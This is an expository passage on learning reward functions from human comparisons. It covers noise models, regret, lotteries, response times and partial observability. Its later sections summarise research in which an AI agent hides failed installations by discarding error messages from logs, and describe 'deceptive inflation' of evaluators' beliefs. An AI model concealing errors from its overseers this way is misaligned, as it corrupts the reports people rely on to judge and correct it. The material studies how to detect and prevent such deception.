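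Noiseless comparisons of fragments can be equally uninformative. Comparing two single transitions shows which has the higher reward, and comparing a transition with the empty fragment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. By Theorem 3.10 in the same paper, the only changes that can go undetected are therefore changes to the rewards of impossible transitions and changes that keep the rewards in the same order and leave zero at zero. Positive scaling and changes to the rewards of impossible transitions always go undetected. In some environments these are the only undetected changes, while in others every order-preserving change that leaves zero at zero also goes undetected.

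The example is at the upper limit. Its rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and no fragment collects more than one nonzero reward, so longer fragments add no information about the sizes of the rewards. Even an evaluator who compared every pair of fragments perfectly would not notice the cut in the largest reward from 4 to 1.5.

The missing information matters only when outcomes are uncertain. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) shows that if the outcome of every action is certain, two reward functions that rank all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies. The agent can then choose any trajectory, so it only has to find the best one. When gambling may lead to W or L, the agent has to weigh a gain against a loss, so it needs to know their sizes.

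### Knox's argument against the usual model

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study the usual model of preferences between short clips, in which people compare the total reward of each clip. They prove that under this model, even infinitely many preferences don't guarantee finding a reward function with the right optimal policies if the evaluator never errs, if trajectories from the same state can have different lengths, or if each clip contains only one transition.

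The cut in W's reward shows the failure without noise. Another failure can occur when trajectories differ in length. Suppose the evaluator compares clips with equal numbers of steps, recordings stop when the task ends, and we subtract 2 from each of the six rewards. These comparisons can't detect the change. But gambling takes two steps and playing safe takes one, so gambling's value falls from 2 to 2 − 2 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.8, while playing safe falls from 1 to −1 and becomes the better choice. Noise doesn't help, because the gaps between the clips haven't changed.

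Clips of one transition also carry no information about the discount, since they contain no later reward to discount. If the reward of 4 came on leaving W instead of on entering it, gambling would be worth 2γ on average. It would be the better action with γ = 0.9 and the worse one with γ = 0.4, but an evaluator of single transitions would give the same answers in both cases.

These results are consistent with the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, but they show how much those theorems depend on assuming a known discount, Boltzmann noise and a much wider choice of comparisons.

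Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a clip is the sum of −A⋆(s, a) over its actions, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. In the original example, gambling has zero regret whether it leads to W or L, and playing safe has a regret of 1. After the cut, gambling has a regret of 0.25 and playing safe has none. An evaluator who compared regrets without error would therefore prefer L to safe before the cut and safe to W after it, revealing that the best action had changed.

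Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many preferences of this kind identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. In their data from a grid-world game, the regret model also predicted people's choices better than the usual model did. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which they expect to be less true of people with less expertise. It also leaves out luck, so it can't be used to work out how an action's reward is split among its outcomes.

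### Recovering sizes without noise

We can also learn how large the gaps are without noise, by offering a perfect evaluator options that involve chance. Suppose the evaluator chooses between the safe trajectory for certain and a lottery that gives the W trajectory with probability p and the L trajectory otherwise. The lottery has an expected return of 4p, so the evaluator is indifferent when p = 0.25. If W had a return of only 1.5, the evaluator would be indifferent when p = 2/3.

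The experimenter can find this point by repeatedly halving the range of p. If the evaluator prefers the lottery at p = 0.5, the next question uses p = 0.25. Ten questions narrow p to a range of about 0.001.

Skalse and colleagues apply the same idea to every trajectory from a state. Some trajectories have the highest and lowest returns, so every other return equals the expected return of some lottery between those two. The probability p places each return on a scale from the worst trajectory to the best, but the preferences don't determine the length of that scale in reward units. Their Theorem 3.12 therefore states that preferences over lotteries of full trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions. A Boltzmann evaluator with an unknown β leaves exactly the same ambiguity. The lottery result applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern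 theorem from economics to returns. That theorem says that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to an additive constant and a positive factor.

Relying on a person's judgement of probabilities is a drawback, because an evaluator who treats a chance of 0.25 as if it were 0.35 will distort the scale.

Comparisons without noise or lotteries can also be enough if the set of trajectories is rich. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

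G₁(ξ) = b · G₂(ξ) + a for every ξ, with b > 0.

The rewards can then differ only by positive scaling and k-initial shaping. Because the sequences can start in any state, this shaping can only add the same constant to every reward.

An order over trajectories can determine the sizes of rewards. Suppose that at every step the agent can collect 0, 1 or w, and its choice never affects what is available later. With γ = 0.9, compare collecting w once, at the start, with collecting 1 at each of the first few steps. Four such steps return 3.44 and five return 4.10. If w = 4, the evaluator prefers w to the four steps but not to the five, so w must lie between 3.44 and 4.10. Skipping some steps allows finer comparisons. For example, collecting 1 at the first four steps and the seventh returns 3.97, and the evaluator still prefers w, so w must be greater than 3.97.

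If γ is at least 0.5, sums of this kind can equal any number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so some sequence ties exactly with any w in that range. If γ = 0.4, a sequence that collects 1 at the first step returns at least 1, and a sequence that doesn't returns at most 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so these sums can't determine a w of 0.8, though other comparisons might. Skalse and Abate say it isn't clear whether the theorem needs the condition on γ or only their proof does.

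Their theorem concerns all sequences, including those the environment can't produce. They point out that it fails if we compare only possible trajectories in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent moves along branches and gets no reward after reaching the end of one. The reward can then be changed to transform the returns in any way. The example is such a tree, which is why the comparisons don't reveal the cut from 4 to 1.5.

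Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer can make an agent cautious by replacing its return with, say, the logarithm of the return. They consider the set of all sequences more relevant to that question, because a reward function built around one tree requires detailed knowledge of the environment and stops working in another. In reward learning, however, the restricted case is more common, because an evaluator usually sees recordings from one environment.

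An experimenter can escape the restriction by showing evaluators trajectories that never happened. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this for tasks such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. Language models choose a few measurable features, such as the fraction of the population in critical condition. A program then creates imagined trajectories by picking a random total for each feature from a plausible range, and an evaluator compares them. Many of these trajectories may be physically implausible.

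The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features. Because the feature totals vary continuously, even an evaluator who never errs reveals the ratio of any two weights through the trade-offs between those features that leave the evaluator indifferent. For noiseless preferences, the method searches for weights that give each preferred trajectory a reward at least ε higher than the alternative, while limiting the sum of the absolute weights to a bound B. Without the bound, any solution could be multiplied by 10 and still satisfy every preference, so the choice of ε and B sets the scale. In tests on lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, the method produced rewards closer to the true ones than those a language model wrote directly. The preferences came from a simulated evaluator or a language model, so the tests don't show how well people can judge such trajectories.

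### What kind of noise is informative

Let F be the function that turns a gap in return into a choice probability. The proof of Theorem 3.9 uses only the fact that F is known and strictly increasing, so Thurstone's normal curve determines the reward up to the same equivalence class as the logistic function does.

The proof fails if the evaluator errs at a constant rate, because the comparisons then reveal only the order of the trajectories. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on repeating each comparison without limit.

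Assuming the wrong function distorts the estimated reward gaps. Suppose the evaluator follows the Boltzmann formula but an analyst assumes a normal curve. The probabilities of 0.953 for W over safe and 0.731 for safe over L would then give gaps of 1.67 and 0.62, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 3. The analyst could discover the error by having the evaluator compare W with L directly. The two gaps add up to 2.29, so under the normal curve they imply that the evaluator prefers W with probability 0.989, while the true probability is 0.982. But it would take about 1,500 answers to this comparison to reduce the standard error to half the difference.

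If we know only that F is increasing, a higher probability still means a larger gap in return. Since 0.953 is more than 0.731, W beats the safe trajectory by more than the safe trajectory beats L. If we set L's return to 0 and the safe trajectory's to 1, W must return more than 2, which rules out 1.5. Gambling is therefore the best action at even odds. But W could return 2.1 or 20. If gambling reached W only one time in ten, it would be worthwhile only if W returned more than 10, and we couldn't tell whether it does.

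Gerard Debreu studied this situation in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He gave conditions under which choice probabilities order the differences in utility between options, which then determines the utilities up to an added constant and a positive factor. One condition is that the options are rich enough to produce every intermediate probability. The four trajectories in the example fall far short of this, so the order of their gaps is consistent with any return for W between 2 and infinity.

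### When sensitivity varies from pair to pair

All of these models assume that β is the same for every question. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption. People have limited time and attention, and some differences are harder to notice than others, so the log-odds in Xing's model are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the evaluator would see after full deliberation. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. The term η stands for influences that have nothing to do with quality, such as the order or format in which the options appear.

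A probability near one half can then mean that the options are almost equally good, or that one is much better for a reason that is hard to spot, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. The usual model always assumes that the options are almost equally good.

Xing proves that the answers alone can't separate reward, attention and the other influences. Even if η is zero, any reward function that puts each pair in the right order fits the data if β can differ between pairs. In the example, a reward of 1.5 for W fits perfectly if β is 6 for W against safe, 2.67 for W against L and 1 for safe against L. Noisy answers then reveal only the order of each pair, as perfect answers would. If η can also vary freely, every reward function fits, including one that ranks L first.

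Stable differences between people do much less damage, because we can estimate each person's β relative to the others, but the analyst has to allow for them. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and finds that the most responsive person was six times as sensitive as the least responsive. If annotators who differ this much judge different pairs and the analyst pools their answers, β will seem to vary from pair to pair.

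Low sensitivity also makes answers more expensive. To decide which of two options is better when the gap is δ, with at most an α chance of being wrong, Xing shows that one needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

answers. With βδ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 that is 324, and if β is half as large it is 1,296.

Developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model without checking whether β is constant. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more, so if no set of scores fits exactly, the result depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

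In an example from Xing, the result is the wrong ranking. Options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds | Probability of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the three pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The model ranks B first because B's large, easily noticed win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. If the developer had compared B with C less than about half as often as each of the other pairs, the model would have ranked A first with the same evaluators.

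For a Boltzmann evaluator with constant β, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero because each option's return appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, a sign that the evaluator doesn't fit this model. Xing proves that some set of scores can exactly reproduce the log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every such cycle.

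Xing applies this test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Removing ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single set of scores was correct. Fewer than 1% of these simulations produced a share as large as 4.2%. The misfit is small, at about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Varying attention is only one possible cause, since the data combine many people and prompts.

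Even perfectly attentive evaluators can have cyclic preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who judges robots by position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. This person may prefer the first robot to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A group can also have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. No reward function can represent such preferences, so there is no scale to recover. The paper proposes searching directly for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and proves that for a broad class of processes a computer can find one exactly in a reasonable time.

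Pukdee and colleagues show that a developer can also guarantee that the model fits by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently from two separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. The score of a response is then the logarithm of its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. A response that the strong model produces four times as often as the weak one scores log 4 ≈ 1.39. The scale of such a reward reflects how much the two sources differ, not how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

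### Response times as extra evidence

Response times might separate a small gap from low attention if the answers can't. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the experiment with rotated bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing calculates that a single answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little given that there were four possible sizes, but hundreds of times more than the answer carried.

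*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses response times to train reward models. Some people are slower than others and some texts take longer to read, so the method compares times only within a group of similar questions, such as those answered by one annotator. It ranks the questions in each group by response time and trains the model to predict larger reward gaps for those answered faster. If a group contains only one question, the method reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry training.

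In the example, suppose an evaluator takes 1.2 seconds to pick W over L, 1.7 seconds to pick W over safe and 2.3 seconds to pick safe over L. The order of the times suggests that W beats safe by more than safe beats L. That rules out the reward of 1.5 for W even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, just as the order of the probabilities did for an unknown F.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial preferences with simulated response times that varied between groups. The method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same performance, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the times. Simulated times are a favourable test, however, because the simulation builds in the link between speed and strength of preference. Real annotators may hesitate because a text is long or a question is unfamiliar. Xing likewise cautions that judging the angle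 of a bar is a perceptual task, and that response times may behave differently when people compare AI outputs.

### Where the scale matters

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that positive scaling leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Someone who only wants an optimal policy can therefore set β to 1.

Some training algorithms maximise expected return plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, weighted by α. In the example, A is the only state with a choice, and gambling there is worth 1 more than playing safe, so an agent trained this way gambles with probability σ(1/α). With α = 1 the probability is 0.731, and doubling the rewards raises it to σ(2) ≈ 0.881. Theorem 3.3 therefore doesn't include positive scaling among the changes that leave such a policy the same.

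Developers of language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, equal to α times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α),

where π₀ is the reference model and r(y) is the reward of response y. Suppose the reference model gives a better response with probability 0.1 and a worse one with probability 0.9, and the better response has a reward 1 higher. With α = 1, training raises its probability to 0.23. If the rewards come from annotators who are twice as sensitive, the learned gap is 2 and training raises the probability to 0.45. The second model moves much further from the reference, although the annotators' preferences are the same. Developers can compensate by adjusting α, since only the ratio r/α matters, but an α that works well with one reward model may be too weak or too strong for the next.

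Scale also affects the training of the reward model. Knox and colleagues point out that if the training objective includes other terms, such as a penalty on large rewards, rescaling the rewards changes those terms too. Changing β adjusts how decisive the predicted choices are without affecting those terms.

Adding rewards is the riskiest case. For example, one group of annotators might judge helpfulness with β = 1 and another might judge safety with β = 2, while a developer fits both sets of answers with β = 1 and adds the results.

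| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 |
| Y | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 |

X has the higher true total, but the developer's model prefers Y because the safety annotators' greater sensitivity has doubled the weight of safety. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever a single reward function can express a trade-off between several rewards, a weighted sum of them can too. Such a trade-off is therefore fully specified by its weights, which separate comparisons for each quality don't determine. The developer would have to ask some annotators which response is better overall. The log-odds of their choices are a weighted sum of the learned gaps in helpfulness and safety, so two suitably different questions, repeated often enough, determine the ratio of the weights, even if those annotators' own β is unknown.

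## What if the evaluator sees only part of the trajectory?

So far, the evaluator has watched every recording in full, which people often can't do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching the video sometimes approved the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it.

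*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Boltzmann model to evaluators who see only part of the trajectory. The evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the returns expected under that belief.

### Comparing expected returns

In this model the reward depends only on the state, and every trajectory has the same number of steps. Let B(ξ | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to trajectory ξ after seeing observation o. These probabilities form a matrix **B** with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying it by the list of returns G gives the expected return after each observation:

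(**B**G)(o) = Σ B(ξ | o) G(ξ), summed over all trajectories ξ.

The evaluator then chooses with the usual noise:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[(**B**G)(o) − (**B**G)(o′)]).

An evaluator who sees the whole trajectory gives it probability 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary Boltzmann comparison. In this case, the choice probabilities determine the returns of all trajectories up to one constant added to all of them, and therefore determine the optimal policies. Lang and colleagues restate this result from Skalse and colleagues as Proposition 3.1.

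Suppose the recordings in our example go blank when the agent gambles, so the W and L trajectories look the same. If the evaluator believes the agent reached W with probability 0.8, the blank recording has an expected return of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers it to the safe trajectory with probability σ(2.2) ≈ 0.900. Raising W's return by 1 and lowering L's by 4 leaves the expected return at 3.2, so no comparison can reveal the change.

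### The remaining ambiguity

Theorem 5.2 describes all such changes. A return function G̃ gives the same choice probabilities as the true return function G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to ker **B** ∩ im Γ.

The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. One such change adds 1 to W and subtracts 4 from L.

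Γ maps a reward function to a list of returns. Its image, im Γ, contains every list that some reward function can produce. Trajectories often share states, so it may be impossible to raise the return of one without changing the returns of others.

An undetectable change must lie in both the kernel and the image. A change outside the kernel alters an expected return and therefore some choice probability. No reward function can produce a change outside the image, so the learner can rule it out. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of the two sets the ambiguity.

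The proof starts from the log-odds, which determine the differences between expected returns. If G̃ and G give the same choices, then **B**G̃ and **B**G differ by a constant c. The evaluator's probabilities sum to 1 after every observation, so averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, and

**B**(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

The difference G̃ − G − c is therefore in the kernel. It is also in the image, because G̃, G and c are all returns of reward functions, with c coming from a reward that is the same in every state. Conversely, adding a member of the ambiguity and a constant shifts every expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the evaluator's choices.

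### An example with hidden errors

In the paper's first example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, which carry a penalty of 1 in the table.

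| After installing the drivers, the agent | The log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | drivers installed | 1 |
| installs CUDA normally and succeeds | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| installs CUDA normally and fails | drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| discards errors and succeeds | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| discards errors and fails | drivers installed | −5 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, installing CUDA normally has an expected return of 3.5. Discarding errors gives 3, and stopping gives 1.

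When the log shows a success, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was discarding errors. If they consider both possibilities equally likely, we can raise the return of the success with discarded errors from 11 to 15 and lower that of the normal success from 11 to 7 without changing the evaluator's choices, because the average stays at 11. The expected return is now 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.5 for installing normally and 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5 for discarding errors. An agent trained on these rewards would hide its errors, even though the learner used a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and fitted every choice perfectly. Moving the two returns apart by slightly more than 0.5 each is enough to change the best policy.

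That change trades one success against another. A short calculation that isn't in the paper shows that the evaluator can misjudge the hidden failure too. The agent can also try to install CUDA without the drivers, which always fails and returns −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it isn't. Doing nothing returns 0. Lang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that shows only the drivers. Let the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure be 0.5 in both cases.

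If we raise the reward for a hidden failure by 40, and the rewards for a visible failure and for either kind of success by 20, the expected return of every possible log rises by exactly 20, so no choice probability changes. But the best policy is now to skip the drivers, attempt an installation that is certain to fail, and discard the error. This policy returns 34 under the new rewards, though its true return is −6. Installing the drivers first and then discarding errors returns 33 under the new rewards.

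If the evaluator suspected one log more than the other, this change would be visible because the expected returns of the two logs would rise by different amounts, but the trade between the two successes would remain hidden.

### An example without ambiguity

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A normal installation of NumPy logs only errors, so a successful one looks the same to the evaluator as stopping after Python. The agent can also choose a detailed log, which proves that the installation succeeded but which the evaluator would rather not read.

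The only change in the kernel raises the return of the quiet success and lowers the return of stopping after Python, or the reverse. But the other trajectories, which the evaluator can identify with certainty, already determine the return of stopping after Python:

G(stop after Python) = G(Python, then NumPy fails) − G(NumPy fails without Python) + G(do nothing).

The returns of the two failures differ by the value of having Python. Adding this value to the return of doing nothing gives the return of stopping after Python. A reward function therefore cannot change the return of stopping after Python without changing another return, so the kernel and the image intersect only at zero. Suppose the evaluator sees the unclear log, gives a quiet success probability 0.9 and stopping probability 0.1, and values the log 4.5 higher than stopping. Then a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more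 than stopping.

In another example from the paper, two hidden states look the same, but the process tends to stay hidden longer after entering one than the other. The evaluator's belief about which state was entered therefore depends on how long the process stays hidden, and comparing hidden stretches of different lengths determines both rewards.

Random errors in what the evaluator sees don't necessarily create ambiguity either. Lang and colleagues consider two actions with rewards of −1 and 2, where the evaluator sees the right action two thirds of the time and the wrong one otherwise. An evaluator who starts with even odds and updates correctly values the two observations at 0 and 1. This gap is a third of the true gap of 3, so a learner who knows the error rate can recover the true gap, even without knowing what the evaluator saw each time. But this fails with three actions if one of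 them produces each observation exactly as often as an even mixture of the other two.

### Why this is worse than redistribution

The hidden gamble resembles successor-state redistribution because in both cases the data determine only an average over outcomes. If the evaluator correctly believes that each outcome has probability one half, the undetectable changes add d to W and subtract d from L, so the expected value of gambling stays at 2.

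An evaluator who gives W a probability of 0.8 allows different changes, adding d to W and subtracting 4d from L. At the true odds, gambling is worth

½(4 + d) + ½(0 − 4d) = 2 − 1.5d.

With d = 1 it is worth 0.5, less than playing safe, so the learned reward gives the wrong optimal policy in the same environment where the evaluator made the comparisons. A redistribution could cause this error only if the odds changed later, but here the mistaken belief is enough.

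Accurate beliefs may not help an evaluator when the agent controls what is hidden. An evaluator may correctly believe that half of the successful CUDA installations discarded errors, but the agent can learn to discard them every time. Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their average valuation would equal the policy's true expected return. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and training also keeps changing the policy.

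The ambiguity can be large enough to change which action looks best. Suppose the evaluator can't tell two of three actions apart and considers both possible. Lang and colleagues show that, whatever the true rewards are, each of these two actions is ranked first by some reward function consistent with the choices. We can raise one action's reward as far as we like and lower the other's to keep the average fixed.

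Modelling the evaluator's beliefs can lead to a worse choice than ignoring them. If the lookalikes each have a reward of 1 and the third action has a reward of 2, a learner that treats the evaluator's valuations as the true rewards will correctly choose the third action. A learner that models the evaluator as thinking the lookalikes equally likely may instead assign them rewards of 5 and −3 and choose the one with 5. Both learners fit the data perfectly, because 5 and −3 also average 1.

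### Testing a learner that models beliefs

A learner that takes valuations at face value usually runs into problems too. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, the learner assigns every trajectory the return that the evaluator expects after seeing that observation. The agent then maximizes how good it looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, it gives up some true return to stop evaluators from underestimating it. They prove that if one policy looks best but isn't, and another is truly best but doesn't look it, the first must do at least one of these things relative to the second.

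They tested both learners on the two installation tasks with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Each learner received the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories and fitted a reward for each state by logistic regression. A standard algorithm then computed the optimal policy. The penalty for hidden errors or detailed logs was 1. They repeated the training ten times for each row.

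| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Policy from face-value learner | Policy from belief-modelling learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that the log hides a failure | install, discard errors | install, discard errors | install normally |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that the log hides a failure | install normally | stop after drivers | stop after drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that a quiet log means success | stop after Python | install normally | install normally |
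| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that a quiet log means success | install with detailed log | install normally | install normally |

All ten repetitions gave the same policy in every case. The face-value learner was wrong in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs corrected three of them.

In the first row, the face-value learner hides errors because the evaluator values an unclear log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, while a visible failure returns −4. Discarding errors therefore seems to be worth 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a normal installation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) gives the general condition. It defines a policy's evaluation error as its apparent return minus its true return. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true return it loses. Here, discarding errors lowers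 the true return by 0.5 and raises the evaluation error by 1.5.

A sufficiently suspicious evaluator removes this incentive. When CUDA is worth installing, the theory predicts that the face-value learner stops hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding them. With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83. The learned policies switched exactly where the theory predicted for the penalties and beliefs that Lang and colleagues tried.

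The belief-modelling learner fails in the first row because of the ambiguity between the two successes. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct policy to luck. Four settings with exact probabilities and a simulated evaluator show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about human evaluators.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

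Even without ambiguity, a learner will rarely know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors. Suppose that ker **B** ∩ im Γ contains only zero and the learner uses **B** + Δ instead of **B**, where the size of Δ is at most a sufficiently small ρ. If the learner picks the return function whose expected returns under the wrong beliefs come closest to the true expected returns, then

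‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(x, y), with Q(x, y) = xy(12xy² + 1).

Here y measures how much **B** can magnify a list of returns in im Γ, and x is large when **B** nearly cancels such a list. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's expected return, so a policy that is optimal for the learned returns falls short of the best policy by at most twice the bound.

The NumPy example shows why x matters. If the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8, the learner values the success at 4.5/0.8 ≈ 5.6 more than stopping, instead of 5. If the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, the unclear log is worth 0.5 more than stopping to the evaluator, and the learner values the quiet success at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A success with a detailed log is worth 4, so the agent will wrongly choose the detailed log. The learner misjudged the belief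 by 0.1 in both cases, but only the second mistake changes the agent's behaviour.

### Finding out what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues stress that their method requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which can differ from person to person. Because nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a complex environment, they suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about.

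Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. In their model, a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator judges an observation by the features they believe it has. Their main analysis assumes that the evaluator gives these judgements as numbers, and an appendix covers the case where the evaluator makes choices instead.

In one example, an evaluator judges blocks of code by whether they contain a security vulnerability, whether they have a syntax error, how simple they are and whether they are valid. The evaluator sees four blocks and believes that none has a vulnerability, although one does. The judgements then carry no information about the reward for vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities can fit the judgements perfectly.

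Adding a fifth block, in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. The evaluator believes that this block and the misjudged one differ only in the vulnerability, so the difference between the two judgements is the reward for a vulnerability. If the evaluator values the fifth block 5 lower than the misjudged one, the learner can subtract 5 from the misjudged block's value. To do this, the learner must know that the misjudged block contains a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it.

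More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believes they have seen. Evaluators can therefore be wrong about some trajectories as long as their beliefs about others satisfy this condition.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the beliefs exactly. They prove that a learner can use a broader model of the beliefs if it can represent every combination of returns and judgements that the true model can. If the broader model leaves no ambiguity, the learner recovers the correct returns. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, on the hypothesis that human concepts are weighted sums of its features. They haven't tested the proposal, and a broader model can be more ambiguous than the true one.

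The learner may also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a system that sees a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals, beliefs or mood. A reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish two conversations that have reached the same words from different histories. Adding the system's estimate of the hidden state can help the model tell them apart, but the paper finds that whether this improves the learned reward depends on the estimate's accuracy and the available preference data.

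Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to depend less on a model of the evaluator's beliefs. Developers could combine many quick judgements of partial recordings with a few slower judgements of complete ones. In the CUDA example, a complete recording of each kind of success would show the evaluator which one discarded errors, and comparing the two would stop a higher reward for one from being offset by a lower reward for the other. Evaluators could also question the AI about what it did, but getting truthful answers is an unsolved problem.

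## How much more do comparisons reveal than an optimal policy needs?

In the example, comparisons by an evaluator who watches full recordings determine the exact values of three gaps, x = 3, y = −1 and z = 0, which separate the W, L and B trajectories from the safe one. At even odds, gambling is worth ½x + ½y more than playing safe, so it is the best action at A whenever x + y is positive. An engineer who just wants an optimal policy for this process needs only the sign of x + y, not the value of each gap.

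### Ordering the data sources

Skalse and colleagues use the relation f ≤ g to draw a diagram of data sources, with an arrow from each source to those that are at least as ambiguous. Four of them form a chain, from least to most ambiguous: noisy comparisons of all fragments, noisy comparisons of full trajectories, the Boltzmann-rational policy, and the set of optimal policies.

If we know the discount, β and the transition probabilities, we can use comparisons of fragments to predict comparisons of full trajectories, use those to predict a demonstrator's behavior, and use that behavior to find an optimal policy. In the example, comparisons of fragments give all six rewards, which we can add up to get the four returns and predict every comparison of full trajectories. The gaps between full trajectories are 3 and −1 with even odds, so gambling is worth 1 more than playing safe on average, and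 a demonstrator with β = 1 gambles with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731. The demonstrator takes the better action more often, so an optimal policy gambles.

None of these steps can be reversed. If we know only that gambling is best, we can't tell whether the demonstrator gambles 73% or 99% of the time. The 73% implies that x + y = 2, but the gaps could be 3 and −1 or 1 and 1. Even the full set of returns doesn't determine how W's reward is split between entering and leaving it.

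Inferring the Boltzmann-rational policy from comparisons of full trajectories requires every state to be reachable, because a policy specifies behaviour even in states that the process never visits. Suppose B had a second action, but the process always started at A and never reached B. Comparisons of full trajectories could not determine which action the demonstrator would prefer at B. They would still determine everything that could be learned from recordings of the demonstrator, since no recording would include B.

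The complete diagram has branches because some sources of information can't be ranked by how much they reveal about the reward function. For example, Q-values determine the Boltzmann-rational policy, but Q-values and comparisons of full trajectories each reveal something that the other doesn't.

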